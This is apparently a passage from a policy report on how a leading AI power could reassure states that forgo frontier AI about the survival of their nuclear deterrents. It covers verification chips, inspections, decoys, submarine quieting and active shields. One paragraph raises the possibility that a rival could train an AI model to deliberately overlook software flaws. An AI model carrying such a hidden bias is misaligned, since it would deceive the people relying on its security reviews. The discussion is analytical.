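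Joint processing would go further. A computer that both sides trusted would examine the images and report only the number of launchers. Aarne and Petrie suggest how rivals could build AI chips that both sides would trust. Each side would supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Two nested secure enclosures, one made by each side, would protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie designed this for monitoring AI development, but it might also work for satellite images.

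Britain and Norway have developed and tested a simpler device of this kind for inspecting warheads. It measures the radiation from an object and shows inspectors only a green or red light, so they can confirm what the object is without learning how it works. Those trials did not involve AI or moving targets.

All of these methods can restrict information that the monitored state hands over or that a joint body collects, but they cannot restrict images from the verifier's own satellites. The United States would already have those images before it sent copies to a joint computer. Requiring it to delete them after 30 days would not help much either, because an attacker needs recent images more than old ones and could secretly keep a copy. Sharing less information works best where it replaces something more intrusive, such as on-site inspection.

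Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that tells each side only whether the other is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the monitor to report violations and to keep its secrets.

### Inspecting computers near nuclear forces

A state that gave up frontier AI would also have to prove it had done so, which could expose its nuclear forces in another way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for such an agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and prohibit running more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside monitored facilities.

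Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 and use about 16 kilowatts, so they would fit easily in a military building. A navy might use that many to process sonar recordings, or a command centre might use them to analyse warnings of attack. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, records of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where another state suspects cheating. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

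Challenge inspections at a nuclear command centre could reveal its layout, staff, communications and power supply. The intelligence agencies that helped choose the sites might also select military targets. A state can reasonably fear that inspections will be used against it, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated UN weapons inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. He obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service largely for that reason, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

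Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to eventually reduce the number of inspections, and they favour non-invasive ways of checking on researchers. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body oversee the factories that make their self-reporting chips, with a representative of each major bloc on site and checks on the staff for links to intelligence agencies. Moving most of the scrutiny to chip factories would keep inspectors away from many military sites, but someone would still have to look for chips made before the system existed.

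The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. This works when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but inspectors who need to know what a computer is doing would learn little if the host could log it off.

Exempting command sites altogether would protect them better. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this arrangement, arguing that Iran would probably have found complete transparency too dangerous and that partial monitoring can be enough.

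Whether it would be enough for AI depends on how many chips the exempt sites could hold. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, 16 would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while 1,000 would need a month. A forgoing state could therefore safely keep inspectors out of a command centre with a few dozen chips, but other states would have to be confident that it had not hidden a thousand there. They could partly check this by tracking new chips from the factory and measuring the site's power supply from outside. A thousand chips would use about a megawatt, though a large command centre might use that much for other purposes.

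The inspections would also be less balanced than Scher and colleagues intend. In their plan, the United States and China both stop, and each can check the other. Under an agreement that let a leading AI power continue, the state that stopped would open its computers to inspection by a rival that was still improving its means of attack. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons could make this easier to accept, if they did not pass what they saw to the leading power.

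## Helping other states protect their own deterrents

A leading AI power could also reassure a forgoing state by helping it make its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. Quieter submarines and more robust command networks would keep working even if a hostile government came to power in Washington or Beijing, so the forgoing state would depend less on the leading power's promise. The leading power would benefit too, since a state that feared losing its nuclear forces might otherwise prepare to fire its missiles at the first sign of attack.

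### Forms of help

The leading power could use its AI to look for flaws in the software that carries the forgoing state's launch orders. Sending that software abroad would show a potential attacker how the network is laid out. The forgoing state could instead borrow a sealed computer containing the model, run it in a building with no outside connection, and destroy the machine afterwards. Its engineers should accept reports of flaws but write the repairs themselves, because they can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, whereas a repair from a rival's AI might contain a new weakness. The rival could also have trained the model to overlook certain flaws, so using a second model from a different power would help. If an American and a Chinese model each missed 10% of the flaws, and their misses were independent, only 1% would escape both.

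Shared early-warning data can help the forgoing state identify research rockets and launches by third countries, but they are less useful for warning of an attack by the leading power itself. Suppose the forgoing state's radar shows missiles coming from the leading power, while the leading power's data show no launch. If the radar is wrong, the leading power will truthfully report that it has fired nothing. If the attack is real, it will probably report the same thing, so its report is almost worthless as evidence. The forgoing state therefore needs its own sensors to detect such an attack, and there is a precedent for helping another state build them. President Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

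The leading power could also explain how it finds the forgoing state's submarines and launchers. It might reveal that a certain pump is audible at a distance, or that launcher crews always use their radios before they move. The forgoing state could check the claim about the pump by recording its own submarine. But the leading power would lose a source of intelligence, and other navies might learn how to find the leading power's submarines. The leading power could also reveal some weaknesses and conceal others.

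Quieting a submarine is harder than finding out that it is noisy. The methods Stefanick describes include isolating machinery from the hull, improving propellers, and adding coatings that absorb sonar pulses. A submarine can also detect an incoming pulse and emit sound that partly cancels the echo. These methods require technicians who can build and maintain machines to very fine tolerances, so drawings alone would be of little help. Stefanick thinks China could acquire these skills by itself, as it did for advanced jet engines.

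For mobile launchers, the most useful help may be testing decoys against the best recognition software. A forgoing state could not do this alone. If 60 decoys were indistinguishable from 20 real launchers, an attacker with 40 weapons would on average aim only ten at real launchers. The tests should take place on a sealed computer so that the leading power does not learn what the decoys look like.

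Finally, the leading power could let the forgoing state have more launchers or spread them more widely. If better sensors raised an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 90% to 95%, a state with 20 launchers would need 40 to keep an average of two survivors. The leading power would not have to share any secrets, but more launchers would mean more nuclear weapons in the world, and wider dispersal would make them harder to count under a treaty.

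### Why the sea may favour the defender

Stefanick argues that over the next 20 years, new undersea technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. A search has many stages, and the defender can disrupt any of them with noise, jamming or decoys. Sensors and underwater vehicles are also easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast.

He gives the example of ten American attack submarines searching for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square km of sea during a war. He makes assumptions that favour the Americans: their crews know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. Two submarines moving at 10 km an hour would still need 63 days to sweep one of the five areas. Because the target moves, they would need about 180 days for a 95% chance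 of finding it. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, divided about evenly between the Atlantic and Pacific, so this search would occupy around two-fifths of the submarines in one ocean.

The table extends the example to show how much a state could gain from help with hiding. It assumes spherical spreading, so a 3-decibel change alters the detection range by a factor of about 1.4.

| Change | Days for a 95% chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all five within 60 days |
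|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 10% |
| Hunters' sonar improves by 3 decibels | 130 | 25% |
| Hunters' sonar improves by 6 decibels | 90 | 48% |
| Missile submarines become 3 decibels quieter | 250 | 3% |
| Decoys take up a third of the hunters' time | 270 | 3% |

Decoys that waste a third of the hunters' time therefore protect submarines slightly more than 3 decibels of quieting would, and are probably much easier to supply. The table describes a campaign in which the attacker finds submarines one at a time. A sudden disarming strike would be harder, because the attacker would have to locate all five at once.

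Stefanick thinks a navy that wanted to threaten these submarines would do better to follow them from port, starting in peacetime. The defender can counter this by searching behind each departing submarine, which takes little effort because a pursuer has to stay fairly close. Uncrewed vehicles could take turns following a submarine in the open ocean, but only if the next vehicle was always near enough to take over. If the vehicles could signal one another over 10 km, it would take about 100,000 of them to cover 10 million square km.

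The same technology is more practical in defended home waters. There, uncrewed vehicles can recharge nearby and do not always have to hide. Drones with radar might spot the surface traces of attack submarines moving fast in shallow water, and crews on shore could control minefields remotely. The defender can also train its AI on continuous recordings from its own sensors, and it knows which of its vessels were nearby at the time.

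Stefanick's argument partly assumes that Russian and Chinese sensors and software will improve in parallel with those of the United States and its allies. That may not be true of a forgoing state. Without frontier AI, it could fall behind in both, and operating near home would make up for only part of the difference. His argument for the defender therefore also supports helping a forgoing state keep up. He does not discuss Britain and France. Their submarines hide in the open ocean, so the two countries could use mines and coastal sensors mainly around their bases.

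### American precedents

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code. It had good reason to want the Soviet Union to do the same, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He could explain the idea without revealing a design. The locks did not help Soviet weapons survive an attack, so this is a precedent for helping an enemy prevent accidents more than for protecting its deterrent.

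The United States was more careful with the technology itself. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided not to share it with China, and that the Bush administration had decided not to share it with Pakistan. One concern was that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons.

France received much more direct help. *The Covert French Connection* (1989), by the political scientist Richard Ullman, described secret American assistance to French missile and warhead programmes from the early 1970s. US law restricted sharing weapon designs, so American experts used what Ullman called "negative guidance". French scientists explained what they planned to do, and the Americans told them if their approach was wrong. The French could then check the advice with their own experiments. A leading AI power could use the same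 method to help with decoys or submarine machinery. But France was an ally, and Washington still kept the help secret.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to protect the United States from ballistic missiles. He later publicly offered to share the resulting defence system with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. Because the system did not yet exist and a later president would have had to hand it over, accepting the offer would have required as much trust as accepting a restraint pledge.

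Even a signed agreement does not guarantee that help will arrive. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange data on missile launches. The two countries had already run a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when they feared computers would mishandle the date. The Moscow centre never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability. A forgoing state would therefore want most of its help before it gave up frontier AI.

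### Weapons that work only in defence

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in the 1980s that states build "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A weapon that could fire only after detecting an attack on its owner could not be used in a first strike.

Patell and Guest think active shields would have to meet three requirements to reassure a rival. The rival would need confidence that the limits were real, and that the owner was not removing them or building replacements without them. The shields would also have to make up enough of the owner's arsenal that its ordinary weapons could not carry out a first strike. Finally, the shields would have to be hard to deceive. An owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would therefore have reason to argue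 for conditions for unlocking the weapons that it secretly knew how to fake.

A limit based on location would be simpler, because the weapon would only have to determine its own position. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American intercontinental missile, that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. But the limit would also prevent the missile from retaliating against that rival, so the United States could not apply it to every weapon in its deterrent.

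Interceptors pose a different problem because they can also protect an attacker from retaliation. To prevent this, they would have to stay locked if their owner attacked first. No government is likely to accept a lock that could leave its cities undefended against incoming warheads.

Active shields would be more useful if the forgoing state had them. Suppose it has 20 silos and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each with one warhead, so that two survive on average. If short-range interceptors had a 50% chance of stopping each warhead, 11 silos would survive. If the attacker sent two warheads at each silo, six would still survive. A location lock could stop the forgoing state from moving the interceptors, but that state would have to trust that the supplier could not disable them.

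### Legal and political objections

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist" other states in making or acquiring such weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea count as non-nuclear-weapon states because none of them had tested a weapon before 1967.

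The United States could therefore help Russia make a submarine quieter without breaking Article I, but helping Pakistan improve its warheads would probably break it. Supplying Pakistan with decoy trucks or advice on communications is harder to classify, because this would help Pakistan protect weapons it already has. A government could defend such help legally, but many states without nuclear weapons would object that it rewarded Pakistan for staying outside the treaty.

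Recipients may fear that the help they are given contains a hidden back door. Sanger and Broad reported that Pakistani officials suspected American locks could contain a secret "kill switch". A state without frontier AI would be even less able to find a well-hidden flaw. It could protect itself by accepting information it can test and refusing any equipment that handles launch orders. Britain accepts American equipment, including Trident missiles, but the United States is a close ally.

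Helping one state could also alarm others. Japan would worry if the United States protected China's launchers, and India would object to help for Pakistan. Offering India and Pakistan the same advice on decoys would be more balanced, though India's launchers also have to hide from China. American help with submarines would be especially controversial because it could affect a conventional war. Mines and sensors that protect Chinese missile submarines would also endanger American attack submarines, which Stefanick considers key to holding back the Chinese navy in a Taiwan crisis. China could also use better quieting in its attack submarines. Repairs to a nuclear command network would have less effect on a conventional war if the network carried only nuclear orders.

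North Korea is the hardest case because helping it would reward a country that built nuclear weapons in defiance of UN sanctions, and might encourage others to do the same. A restraint pledge would also protect North Korea's weapons, but without giving it any new technology. The United States could limit its help to measures against accidental launch, though these would not address North Korea's fear of a disarming strike.

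A more secure deterrent may also make a state bolder. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Moscow used nuclear threats to shield its 2022 attack on Ukraine, and that the threats slowed and reduced Western help. But Russia already had a secure deterrent, so help that only preserved it against AI would not give Moscow a new advantage. The objection is stronger for Pakistan or North Korea, whose forces are less secure today and which might take more risks if those forces became safer.

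### What threatened states can do for themselves

A state that receives no help protecting its deterrent can build more weapons instead. If an attacker's chance of destroying each mobile launcher rose from 90% to 99%, a state with 20 launchers would need 200 for two to still survive on average. With three warheads on each launcher, that would mean 540 more warheads, many of them probably aimed at the leading power. China's nuclear expansion shows how quickly a build-up can change a rival's calculations. The National Institute for Public Policy says the expansion was "not even a blip" on Washington's radar when New START took effect in 2011. China's reasons are disputed, so its build-up is not clear evidence of how states respond to better means of attack.

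For a state that already has good sensors, launch on warning is cheaper than building more missiles. But it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. It also does little to protect a submarine that an enemy has already found, since torpedoes can sink it without any missile launch to detect. The leading power might therefore save money and reduce the danger to itself by helping a rival hide its forces.

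States can also help themselves by preparing for a rival's advances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' fast-changing AI-enabled forces. A state that forgoes its own frontier AI could spread out its command posts and keep backup radios, but it would find it much harder to keep producing countermeasures.

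### Assistance compared with a pledge

Help protecting a deterrent requires less trust from the recipient than a pledge does, provided the recipient can test what it receives. It can measure whether a repaired submarine pump is quieter, but not whether a rival has stopped training software to find its launchers. The leading power, however, has to trust the recipient more when it gives help than when it makes a pledge. It can make a pledge without revealing its detection methods, but its advice on hiding might reach another rival or help the recipient hunt American submarines.

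A new government of the leading power could abandon a pledge at once, but it could not take back knowledge or decoys already given to the forgoing state. This help would still lose value as the sonar used to hunt submarines improved. If the help were worth 3 decibels and sonar improved by 1 decibel every four years, the benefit would be gone after 12 years. The forgoing state would then need more help, and would again depend on the leading power's goodwill.

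The leading power also sacrifices more by providing assistance than by making a pledge, which it could later abandon. Assistance means permanently giving up intelligence and some of its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war. In Patell and Guest's signalling model, money already spent does not restrain an aggressive leader, but this kind of assistance would make a later attack less likely to succeed. Assistance is therefore more reassuring than a payment, and also harder to obtain.

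Assistance has the clearest advantage over a pledge for mobile launchers, because pledges about them are the hardest to check. The forgoing state could test its decoys against recognition software before signing, but it would need to keep changing them as the software improved.
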